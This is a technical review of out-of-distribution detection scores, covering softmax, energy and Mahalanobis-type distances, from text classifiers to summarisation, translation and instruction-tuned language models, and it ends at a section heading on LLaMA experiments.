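# Do out-of-distribution scores built for text classifiers work on instruction-tuned generative assistants?

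## Softmax, energy and distance scores, and what a generative assistant lacks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Suppose a bank uses a program to sort customer messages into 150 categories. The program will pick a category even when none fits, so the bank wants an alarm for those messages. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel set up standard experiments for this task, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with naming it. Many later methods take a trained classifier, compute a single number from its internals for each input, and raise an alarm when that number passes a threshold.

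Companies now also run generative assistants, which are language models that answer requests in free text. The scores built for classifiers are appealing here too, because they take little compute and need no second model. But each score depends on assumptions about what a classifier is and how it was trained, so this section starts with classifiers.

### The detection task

A text classifier with K classes turns a text x into K raw numbers, the logits z_1 to z_K. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

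```
p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K))
```

The classifier then outputs the class with the highest probability. To compute the logits, the network first condenses the text into a hidden state h, a vector of several hundred numbers or more. The last layer then computes each logit from h, using one weight vector per class.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from a chosen reference distribution, which for a classifier is normally its training set, and OOD if it does not. OOD inputs differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. Far-OOD inputs come from another domain or task, such as a post about motorcycles given to a film-review classifier, while near-OOD inputs come from the same domain but a different class, source or intent. Developers rarely know in advance which kind will appear, so the methods described here use only in-distribution data.

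Researchers usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher alarm score than a random in-distribution input, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it is somewhat less informative about practical use, where a detector needs one.

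Two papers report error at 95% recall under the name FAR95, but they define it differently, so their numbers are not comparable. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, then measure the share of in-distribution inputs it wrongly flags. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then measure the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts.

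### Four scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel. The alarm score is 1 − max p_k. Training pushes nearly all the probability onto one class for familiar examples, and the hope is that unfamiliar examples spread it more evenly. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading MSP as a literal confidence, because the exponential in softmax magnifies small differences between logits. When they gave random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, it still assigned its predicted class a probability of 91%. They found the ranking useful, though, because wrong and OOD examples tend to get lower values than correct ones, even when all the values are high.

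Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argued that MSP discards information which the logits contain. Their energy score, in its simplest form, is

```
E(x) = -log( exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_K) )
```

and higher energy means more OOD. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials (log-sum-exp) is a smooth version of the largest logit, so low energy roughly means that some class has a large logit. Energy and MSP are closely related: the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit plus the energy. Liu and colleagues pointed out that in-distribution inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy. The two tendencies work against each other in the sum, and MSP loses part of the signal. Their illustration uses a classifier of everyday objects and animals. One photograph from its own test data and one photograph of a house number got MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99,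 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD image sets, with 95% of in-distribution images passing, the share of OOD images that passed as well fell from 51.0% under MSP to 33.0% under energy. The gain in average AUROC was much smaller, from 0.909 to 0.919.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy score but not MSP. Suppose three classes have logits (5, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 152.1, so MSP is 148.4 / 152.1 = 0.976. Log-sum-exp is 5.02, so the energy is −5.02. Subtracting 4 from every logit gives (1, −3, −4). This shrinks every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax, so MSP is still 0.976. But log-sum-exp drops to 1.02 and the energy rises to −1.02. The classifier makes the same prediction with the same probabilities, yet a detector with an energy threshold of −3 would accept the input before the shift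 and reject it afterwards.

Training does not determine which of these two versions a classifier ends up with. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which equals log-sum-exp minus the correct logit. Subtracting 4 from every logit lowers both terms by 4, so the loss and its gradient do not change. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) described this degree of freedom and used it to define a probability density over inputs. Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, points out that the shift can be different for every input and that no term of the loss constrains it, so detection by thresholding the energy relies on "regularities that training happens to produce".

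Liu and colleagues claim that cross-entropy training pushes down the energy of in-distribution data. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits sums to zero, so in a simplified picture each training step raises the correct logit and lowers the others by the same total. An example that starts at (0, 0, 0), with log-sum-exp 1.10, might then move to (4, −2, −2), with log-sum-exp 4.00, so its energy has fallen. But (0, −6, −6) would have had exactly the same loss, with a log-sum-exp close to zero. Low energy on in-distribution data is therefore a by-product of how optimisation proceeds. Energy detects OOD inputs to the extent that training doesn't also lower their energy, which is often the case but isn't guaranteed by the loss.

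Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, left the output layer aside and measured distances between hidden states. Their method first computes the mean hidden state μ_c of the training examples in each class c, then one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance (strictly, the squared distance) to the nearest class mean:

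```
M(x) = min over c of  (h - μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h - μ_c)
```

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations along directions in which ordinary examples barely vary. Lee and colleagues motivate the score by noting that if the hidden states of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape, Bayes' rule yields a softmax classifier. They take this as a reason to expect that a trained softmax classifier has hidden states of roughly that form, which is plausible, although a softmax classifier does not imply Gaussian hidden states. Distance should then help where MSP fails, on inputs that lie far from every cloud but deep on one side of a decision boundary, where the softmax probability is high.

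The Mahalanobis score did well on images after two refinements. With the same object classes as in-distribution data, house numbers as OOD data, and a threshold that passed 95% of in-distribution images, MSP detected 32.5% of the OOD images and the Mahalanobis distance alone detected 54.5%. Lee and colleagues raised the latter figure to 96.4% by slightly perturbing the input towards the nearest class and using a weighted combination of distances from several layers.

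Cosine distance is also computed from hidden states. Zhou and colleagues' detector stores the hidden states of a set of in-distribution texts and finds the one with the highest cosine similarity to the new input's hidden state. The out-of-distribution score is one minus that similarity (they omit the constant, which doesn't change the ranking). The method doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix, and it needs no labels once the classifier is trained.

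### How well the scores worked on text classifiers

Zhou and colleagues compared all four scores on classifiers built from RoBERTa-large, a pretrained transformer from 2019. They fine-tuned it separately on four datasets (two of film-review sentiment, one of newsgroup topics and one of question types) and used texts from other tasks as OOD examples, which makes this a far-OOD test. The averages below are for ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

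| Score | Computed from | Needs besides the classifier | AUROC | OOD texts accepted when 95% of in-distribution texts pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | probabilities | nothing | 0.941 | 35.0% |
| Energy | logits | nothing | 0.940 | 34.7% |
| Mahalanobis | hidden state | labelled in-distribution texts | 0.985 | 7.3% |
| Cosine | hidden state | in-distribution texts | 0.982 | 9.7% |

Energy does not outperform MSP here as it did on images, while both distances cut the error by more than two thirds. Adding a training loss that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes classes apart brought the results for Mahalanobis distance to 0.995 and 1.7%.

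Earlier gains had come from better networks. Hendrycks and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews, fed them texts from five unrelated datasets, and scored everything with MSP. A bag-of-words model, which only counts words, reached a mean AUROC of 0.542. Its AUROC on newsgroup posts was 0.17, far below chance, which means that it was usually more confident about posts on hardware or motorcycles than about film reviews. A recurrent network with pretrained word vectors averaged 0.493. Fine-tuned transformers, also scored with MSP, averaged 0.881 for BERT-base and 0.887 for RoBERTa. At a threshold that caught 95% of OOD texts, the share of in-distribution reviews wrongly flagged fell from 88.4% for bag-of-words to 30.5% for BERT-large. RoBERTa had the highest AUROC but wrongly flagged 43.0% of reviews, more than BERT-large, so the choice of metric can change which model ranks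 higher.

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, ran the experiment that comes closest to an assistant's situation. Their main dataset, CLINC150, contains short requests to a digital helper, sorted into 150 intents, and 1,000 unsupported test requests that match no intent. With a fine-tuned RoBERTa, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC only from 0.971 to 0.984, but cut error rates by about 40%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unsupported requests, the detector wrongly rejected 6.8% of supported ones, down from 11.6%. With the threshold set to accept 95% of supported requests, it wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported ones, down from 12.5%. Some of the remaining mistakes were mislabelled test items. Others came from requests close to a supported intent. For example, the detector accepted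 a request to read out a friend's text message because CLINC150 has an intent for sending texts.

Methods of the period generally struggled with OOD inputs that resembled the training data. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with a held-out class from the same dataset as OOD, no method reached an AUROC of 0.80. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.755 on question types, against 0.737 for MSP, and 0.772 on newsgroup topics, against 0.764. Podolskiy and colleagues got far higher scores, although their unsupported requests also came from more or less the same domain as the supported ones. Perhaps 150 narrow intents are more clearly separated than six broad question types.

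*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) splits near-OOD into two conditions: texts of an unseen class, and texts of the same classes from a different source, such as long amateur film reviews when the classifier was trained on short professional ones. With the Mahalanobis distance in RoBERTa-base, fine-tuning raised AUROC on unseen classes from 0.742 to 0.885 but lowered it on changed sources from 0.933 to 0.723. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning removes features that do not help predict the label. The long reviews averaged 230 tokens and the short ones 19. As fine-tuning went on, a probe recovered sentence length from the hidden state less and less accurately, and detection of the long reviews declined in step. On this explanation, the differences a distance score can detect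 depend on which features the last round of training kept. Energy and MSP again performed almost equally, averaging 0.718 and 0.716.

These are historical figures. They describe networks of a few hundred million parameters at most, each with a short, known list of labels.

### From base model to assistant

To build a generative assistant, a developer first trains a base model on a large collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The developer then applies instruction tuning, which continues next-token training on examples of instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, usually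 with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses such comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, each measured relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Post-training comprises instruction tuning, preference tuning and any later reinforcement learning. Next-token training fits the model's probabilities to how often tokens follow one another in a body of text. Preference tuning does not, so the resulting probabilities need not match the frequencies of any text.

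### What the assistant lacks

MSP takes a maximum over classes. An assistant has no classes, but it applies a softmax over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more each time it writes a token. The maximum then measures confidence in a single token rather than in the answer. Asked for the capital of France, an assistant may begin equally well with "Paris", "The" or "It", and if the probability splits evenly between them, the maximum is about 0.33 even though the fact is not in doubt. In the middle of a long surname, the maximum may be close to 1.0 even though the assistant has the wrong person. Marín observes that softmax spreads its probability evenly over a list of options whether they are all equally bad or all equally good. Several equally good options are normal in free text but exceptional for a classifier with well-separated labels.

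The energy score can be defined in the same way for a generative assistant, as the log-sum-exp of the vocabulary logits, but it has the same weakness as in classifiers because training does not fix the overall level of the logits. Next-token training uses cross-entropy, which does not change when every logit at a position shifts by the same amount. RLHF and DPO also work through the probabilities, so they do not fix the level either. In addition, some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities instead of logits. The log-sum-exp of a complete set of log-probabilities is always zero, because the probabilities sum to one, so the energy score cannot be recovered from them.

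The Mahalanobis distance normally needs class means, but Podolskiy and colleagues found that a version with one mean for all in-distribution texts performed about as well as the version with 150. Their analysis suggests that this worked because of how the fine-tuned network arranged the texts. The class means pointed in almost perpendicular directions, and individual texts lay very close to their own class mean (an average cosine similarity of 0.96). In-distribution texts therefore occupied a small part of the hidden space, and unsupported requests showed up in the remaining directions. The same network lacked this pattern before fine-tuning. The detector therefore didn't need labels itself, but it relied on earlier training with labels to arrange the space, and an assistant's post-training doesn't sort texts into classes in this way. A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts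 the distance to a broad background corpus to compensate for some of this missing structure.

A classifier also produces one output of fixed size per input, whereas an assistant produces a sequence of any length, so a softmax score has to combine many distributions into one number. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives longer answers lower scores, even when the model is equally confident in each token. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003. Averaging removes the effect of length but can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the year in a date has 0.10, the geometric mean is 0.93, against 0.95 for an answer without the weak spot. Token entropy, which uses the spread of the whole next-token distribution, also has to be aggregated across tokens. Scores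 based on hidden states require a similar choice, because the vector could come from the last token of the request, from the average over the request, or from the answer.

An assistant also lacks a clear reference distribution. For the sentiment classifier of Zhou and colleagues, the reference is a public file of 67,349 labelled training texts. An assistant is trained on a base corpus, instruction examples and preference comparisons, and it is unclear which of these a new request should resemble. The base corpus is so broad that most ordinary requests resemble something in it. Outsiders often cannot inspect any of the three. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) note in *GEN* that the training data of even deployed image classifiers is probably confidential, and they list the Mahalanobis distance among the methods that need such data. In practice, an experimenter who tests a distance score on an assistant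 chooses a set of texts as the reference. The result describes distance from that set and may have little to do with what the assistant learned from.

### Unfamiliar input, request outside the service, wrong answer

A detector needs a definition of what to detect as well as a score, and there are at least three candidate definitions. For example, a bank might run an assistant to answer questions about its payment cards.

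- Unfamiliar input: a customer asks for the card's credit limit in Faroese. The assistant has met little text of this kind, yet the question is one the bank wants answered, and the answer may well be right.
- Request outside the service: a customer asks for a limerick about a cat. Such text is entirely familiar and the assistant can write a good one, but the bank does not offer limericks.
- Wrong answer: a customer asks how many days there are to dispute a payment. The question is familiar and belongs to the service, and the assistant replies 60 where the bank's terms allow 120.

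With a classifier, wrong labels, requests the service can't handle and unfamiliar inputs often coincide, which may be why one family of scores could serve for all three. Zhou and colleagues count a text as OOD when its true class is missing from the label list. Any label is then wrong, the service has nowhere to route the text, and the text usually looks unlike the training data. When the source changes but the classes stay the same, an unfamiliar text can still get the right label. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on short professional reviews, and it labelled 95.6% of such reviews correctly and 92.8% of long amateur ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar input would have rejected every long review, including those the classifier labelled correctly.

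Hendrycks and Gimpel treated wrong labels and OOD inputs as two separate problems. On their film-review classifier, MSP detected reviews from other sources with an AUROC of 0.94 and misclassified reviews with 0.82. On newsgroup posts, it was better at detecting misclassified posts (0.89) than posts on unseen topics (0.75). Both experiments used the same score and general method, so a good AUROC for one target is weak evidence about another.

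Familiarity depends on the training data and correctness depends on the facts, but scope depends on what the bank decides. The bank could decide tomorrow that writing limericks is part of the service, or that it isn't, without any change to the model. The model's probabilities can't be used to work out that decision unless someone supplies it, either as instructions or as examples of requests the bank does and does not want to handle.

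## First transfer to generated text: summarisation and translation models

Summarisation and translation models fall between text classifiers and assistants. Like assistants, they have no label list and write their output token by token. But each does a single task, and its developer knows which texts it was trained on, so "unlike the training data" still has a clear meaning. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran the main experiment on these models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They applied the classifier scores to generated text and found that the probability-based ones fail on texts close to the training domain. They then adapted the Mahalanobis distance to work without classes.

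### Perplexity as the sequence version of MSP

The models in this experiment have two halves. An encoder turns the source text x into hidden states, one per token. A decoder then writes the output y, choosing each token from a softmax over the vocabulary, given the source and the tokens written so far. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the T chosen tokens into one number:

```
PPL(y | x) = exp( -(1/T) · Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1 ... y_{t-1}, x) )
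```

Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the output has one token and the model picks the most probable one, perplexity is one divided by the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so both scores rank inputs in the same order. Perplexity is thus MSP extended to sequences, with a correction for length. Ren and colleagues also tested more literal extensions, which average either the chosen token's probability or the energy over all output tokens.

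Perplexity may be a poor out-of-distribution score for these models because they assign a probability to the output given the source, but not to the source itself. A very unusual document can therefore have a low perplexity if its summary is easy to predict. In an extreme case, a summariser that Ren and colleagues trained on BBC articles sometimes responded to CNN and Daily Mail articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". Raters gave this summary the lowest possible mark for an article about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police. But once the model has started such a stock sentence, each following token is probably easy to predict.

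### Two Gaussians instead of class means

A summariser is trained on pairs of texts instead of labelled classes, so Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the inputs and another to the outputs. They represented each input by z, the average of the encoder's final-layer hidden states, and each output by w, the same average for the decoder.

1. Take 10,000 training pairs of article and human-written summary. Compute z for each article and w for each summary.
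2. Fit a Gaussian to the z vectors, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and a second Gaussian to the w vectors.
3. Take 10,000 documents from C4, a large and varied collection of web pages, and let the model summarise them. Fit a background Gaussian to the z vectors of these documents, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and another to the w vectors of the generated summaries.
4. For a new document, let the model write its summary and compute z and w.
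5. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of z to the training Gaussian and subtract its distance to the background Gaussian. Do the same for w.

Written out for the input, the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is

```
RMD(z) = (z - μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z - μ)  -  (z - μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z - μ₀)
```

A Mahalanobis distance is minus twice the logarithm of a Gaussian density, up to a constant. RMD therefore compares two possible sources of a text, the training domain and the web at large. A negative value suggests the training domain.

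Subtracting the background distance removes deviations that are common in all text and keeps those that are specific to the domain. As an invented example, suppose hidden states have two independent components, each with mean 0 in both the training data and web text. One reflects length and has variance 1 in both. The other reflects genre and has variance 1 in the training data but 9 on the web. An unusually long news article at (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 9 from the training data, and a chat transcript at (0, 2.5) has a distance of 6.25, so the plain distance wrongly ranks the article as further out. Their distances to the background are 9 and 0.69, so RMD is 0 for the article and 5.56 for the transcript, which puts them in the right order.

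In step 3, the training output Gaussian describes human summaries, while the background output Gaussian describes the model's own. Ren and colleagues use the model's summaries for the background documents because nobody then has to write them, and because the model tends to summarise unfamiliar pages poorly, which increases the contrast with good summaries. The output score therefore measures a mix of how unfamiliar the topic is and how bad the summary is.

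### Results on summaries

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a pretrained summarisation model, on XSum, a set of BBC articles with summaries that are typically one sentence long. They used two other news collections (CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom) as near-OOD data and three collections of informal text (Reddit stories, forum threads, and the chat dialogues of SAMSum) as far-OOD data. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each collection from XSum test articles.

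| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | Forums | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Averaged MSP | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Averaged energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Input Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
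| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

On CNN/DailyMail, all three probability and energy scores fall below chance because the model was usually more confident about these articles than about BBC ones. They do much better on informal text, where energy nearly matches the distance scores. Softmax scores are therefore informative about generated text when the input is very different from the training data, but they mislead when it is only moderately different, as most input to a news summarisation service would be.

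The distances are better everywhere, but on near-OOD text their performance depends heavily on which hidden states they use. On CNN/DailyMail, the plain input distance scores 0.651, and subtracting the background distance raises this to 0.828. The output distance scores 0.944 without that subtraction. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because poor summaries, with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the reference summaries.

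They also tried a supervised alternative, a logistic regression that separates training embeddings from background embeddings. It scored even higher on CNN/DailyMail (0.997 from inputs, 0.989 from outputs). If the training and background Gaussians had the same covariance, the quadratic terms in RMD would cancel, and RMD would also be a linear classifier. But the logistic regression's scores for near-OOD and far-OOD texts largely overlapped, while RMD placed the other news articles between XSum and the chats. That ordering is useful to an operator who wants to keep summarising articles from other newspapers.

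Monte Carlo dropout, an older approach, measures how much a model's output changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off. *Wat zei je?* (Xiao, Gomez and Gal, 2020) used it to detect Dutch sentences given to a German-English translation model. Ren and colleagues tested a version that averages perplexity over ten such runs. It scored 0.497 on CNN/DailyMail, so it removed the bias towards foreign articles but did not detect them, and it took ten times the computation.

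### The legal translations

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained an English-French model on data from WMT15, an annual translation competition, and tested it on nine other datasets. Perplexity again performed poorly, with AUROCs from 0.343 to 0.657. Input RMD scored between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight of them. Subtracting the background distance helped more here than for summaries. On one set of news sentences, the plain input distance scored 0.534 and RMD scored 0.798.

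Every score failed on the ninth set, which consisted of legal texts. Input RMD had an AUROC of 0.389, perplexity 0.392, and the best method 0.511. Ren and colleagues say that the set's overlap in vocabulary with the training data might have contributed to the failure. Of the distinct words in the legal set, 48.8% also occurred in a sample of the training data, a higher share than for any other test set or for held-out sentences from the training source itself (45.4%).

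The quality of the translations supports this reading. On BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality from 0 to 1, the legal translations averaged 0.781 and the held-out in-domain translations 0.674. The legal text is OOD according to its dataset label, but its words are familiar to the model. Rejecting it as OOD would have discarded good translations, just as rejecting the long film reviews would have discarded correct classifications. The low AUROC therefore reflects the choice of label at least as much as the quality of the scores.

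Perplexity has a different problem. It was usually lower on the software texts and film subtitles than on in-domain text (AUROCs of 0.343 and 0.359), even though the model translated them worse (BLEURT 0.588 and 0.552). *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022) points to a similar problem at the word level. Its learned confidence estimate marked medical fragments such as "patho" and "syndrome" as the most uncertain parts of an out-of-domain text, but the softmax probabilities did not.

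### Selective generation

A model can still translate unfamiliar text well, so refusing all of it discards many good translations. Ren and colleagues therefore also studied selective generation, where the system predicts the quality of each output and withholds those with low predicted quality, rather than rejecting inputs for being unfamiliar.

Three crowd workers rated the quality of each of 400 summaries, 100 from each of four collections, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median was taken as the summary's rating. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was then computed between each score and these ratings. It is the share of pairs of summaries that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so 0 means no relation. The signs below are set so that a positive value means the score predicts quality in the right direction.

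| Predictor of quality | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit | SAMSum | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and distances, by regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

Perplexity is informative on BBC articles (τ = 0.256) but loses most of its value on SAMSum chats (τ = 0.068). With only 100 summaries, however, the standard error of τ is about 0.07, so the SAMSum value could well be zero, and the drop is only about two standard errors of the difference. In translation, with 1,000 sentences per set, the correlation falls less, from 0.309 on in-domain text to 0.222 on the Koran, and it rises to 0.389 on legal text.

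In the last column, input RMD has a correlation of 0.336, although it predicts almost nothing within three of the four collections. The collections differ in average quality, from 0.698 for XSum to 0.376 for SAMSum (ratings divided by five), so a score that only distinguishes between collections will do well on the mixture. Such a score is useful when the traffic is mixed, but it cannot identify which of twenty familiar articles has a bad summary. Output RMD does better at this because it also predicts quality within Reddit and SAMSum.

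Combining perplexity with the distances gives the best result on the mixture. Ren and colleagues combined them with a linear regression fitted to an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries. Adding the percentile ranks of perplexity and output RMD works almost as well (0.415) and needs no fitting. They argue that the measures complement each other because perplexity reflects ambiguity in the data, while distance reflects a lack of relevant training data. On XSum alone, however, the regression is no better than perplexity.

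To see what this means for a service, they sorted all the examples by the summed ranks and removed the worst-scoring ones step by step. Reddit stories and chats went first, while almost no XSum or CNN/DailyMail articles were removed until 30% of the examples were gone. In translation, the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles went first, and the legal texts were among the last to go. Keeping the legal texts is therefore correct when the aim is good output, even though it counts as a failure of detection.

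### Scores from the output probabilities alone

Distance-based scores need a model's hidden states, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) used only the probability distributions that a model produces at each step. They averaged MSP and energy along the sequence, as Ren and colleagues had done, and reported no interesting results from using the minimum, maximum or standard deviation instead.

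Their own scores use the whole next-token distribution. One version uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. It computes the divergence between each next-token distribution and the uniform one, then averages the results. The divergence is zero when all tokens are equally likely and largest when one token has all the probability. A parameter α controls how much the many improbable tokens count. Another version requires reference texts. It averages an output's next-token distributions into one, does the same for each reference text, and takes the divergence to the closest reference. This is similar to a nearest-neighbour distance, but uses probabilities instead of hidden states.

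Darrin and colleagues tested small translation models, each for one language pair, and a dialogue model fine-tuned on conversations about tasks such as booking. The average AUROCs were as follows.

| Score | Reference texts | Wrong source language | New domain | New type of dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | no | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Averaged MSP | no | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Averaged energy | no | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
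| Rényi, to uniform | no | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rényi, to closest reference | yes | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis | yes | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Averaged MSP looks far better here than on CNN/DailyMail, partly because some of the tests were easy. Its AUROC was 0.98 when the German-English translator was given Dutch. It fell to 0.73 when the Spanish-English translator was given Catalan, which is closer to Spanish than Dutch is to German, while the Rényi score without references reached 0.91. The translator often copied Catalan sentences into its output unchanged. A detector with a decent AUROC can still be impractical. On new domains, catching 95% of the OOD texts with the Rényi score without references also meant flagging 62% of the in-distribution ones.

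Darrin and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance performs worse than probability scores on new domains. This may not contradict Ren and colleagues, because Darrin and colleagues used the plain distance on encoder states, which was also the weak variant in the English-French experiment, where subtracting the background improved the results. Darrin and colleagues suggest that the plain distance is weak because the encoder states formed several clusters when plotted, and a single Gaussian puts its centre between clusters, where there may be hardly any texts.

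They then checked how translation quality changes when a detector filters the inputs, with the threshold set to remove about 20% of in-distribution texts. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Filtering clearly helped when the source language was wrong. The translations of those sentences had an average BLEU of 18.3, against 60.5 for the right language, and the Rényi score without references removed 83% of them. Filtering did not help with new domains, because the models translated medical and parliamentary texts almost as well (43.3) as everyday sentences (46.9). The Rényi score with references removed 63% of the medical and parliamentary texts, but these were mostly texts the models had translated well, so the average BLEU of the remainder fell to 37.4.

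Averaged MSP did even worse, falling to 33.4. A reversed sign might account for part of this drop, because the paper prints its scores with mixed signs. A high score is supposed to mean OOD, but averaged MSP as printed is highest for confident predictions. The Rényi score with references doesn't have this problem, and its result supports the same conclusion.

### Density scores across three tasks

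*Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* (Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest support for distance-based scores. It covers translation, summarisation and question answering with three pretrained models (mBART, BART and T5). The OOD inputs are texts from other datasets, texts in another language, and in-domain texts with shuffled tokens. The paper compares two distance-based scores with sequence probabilities, token entropy and ensembles. One score is the plain Mahalanobis distance, and the other is a robust variant that first reduces the number of dimensions and limits the influence of outliers. For translation, each ensemble consists of five separately trained models.

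The Mahalanobis distance performed best in most settings, often by a wide margin. Most of the ensemble scores were worse than chance when an English-German translator received French and when a summariser for film reviews received BBC articles. Ren and colleagues saw the same reversal with perplexity, and averaging over several models does not remove it. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a question-answering model given Russian instead of English falls back on a default output driven by token frequency. If so, its confidence reflects that default and has little to do with the question.

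However, the density scores did slightly worse than the alternatives when an English-Russian translator was given French text or Reddit comments, and the robust variant failed with encoder states when XSum was the in-distribution set. Output quality was significantly lower on OOD data in every setting tested, so in these experiments detecting unfamiliar input mostly also meant detecting bad output. The legal translations and the medical texts show that this overlap depends on the choice of datasets.

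### How far these models resemble an assistant

An operator with access to an assistant's internals could in principle compute every score in these experiments. Ren and colleagues expected their method to work on decoder-only models such as GPT-3, but tested only models with a separate encoder. The averaging over tokens can also be changed, and later work on chat models measures distances token by token.

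The training data is a more serious difference. The BBC summariser's 10,000 training pairs show fairly precisely what a normal article and summary look like. An assistant writes one-word answers, essays and code, and a Gaussian wide enough to cover them all would exclude very little, so an operator would have to pick a narrower reference set. Vazhentsev and colleagues partly tested this approach in their question-answering experiment. They used T5 without training it on the questions that served as in-distribution data, and the distance still worked, but those were all short factual questions of one type.

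Darrin and colleagues ran the only test in this group on an instruction-tuned model, BLOOMZ. They asked it to translate everyday sentences into English and treated German as OOD because its base model, BLOOM, had no specific training on German. The scores that had done well on the specialised translators dropped sharply, to 0.51 for averaged energy, 0.58 for the Rényi score without references, and 0.59 for averaged MSP. The scores that use reference texts did somewhat better, at 0.66 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.71 for the Rényi score.

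The experiment does not establish that instruction tuning caused this result, because it has no comparison with the base model and covers only one language. BLOOMZ may also have seen some German in training, since large web collections usually contain some text in languages that nobody deliberately included. Darrin and colleagues had chosen specialised models for their main tests because it is hard to say what counts as OOD for a multilingual model. They had the same difficulty with NLLB, a translation model built to cover as many languages as possible. They could not find a language that was clearly new to it, so they gave it sentences with the wrong language tag. Plain likelihood detected these best, with an AUROC of 0.80, and they concluded that the sentences had not really been OOD.

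## LLaMA models tested with class names as outputs

In the BLOOMZ test, the model wrote free text, and nobody could be sure which languages it had seen. Both difficulties are smaller when a general language model has to act as a classifier. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that proposed the energy score, tried this in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They used LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The model receives a sentence and has to write the name of its class, such as "positive" for a favourable film review. This lets the researchers compute all four classifier scores again, on datasets that earlier work had used with much smaller networks.

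### Reading class scores from a vocabulary

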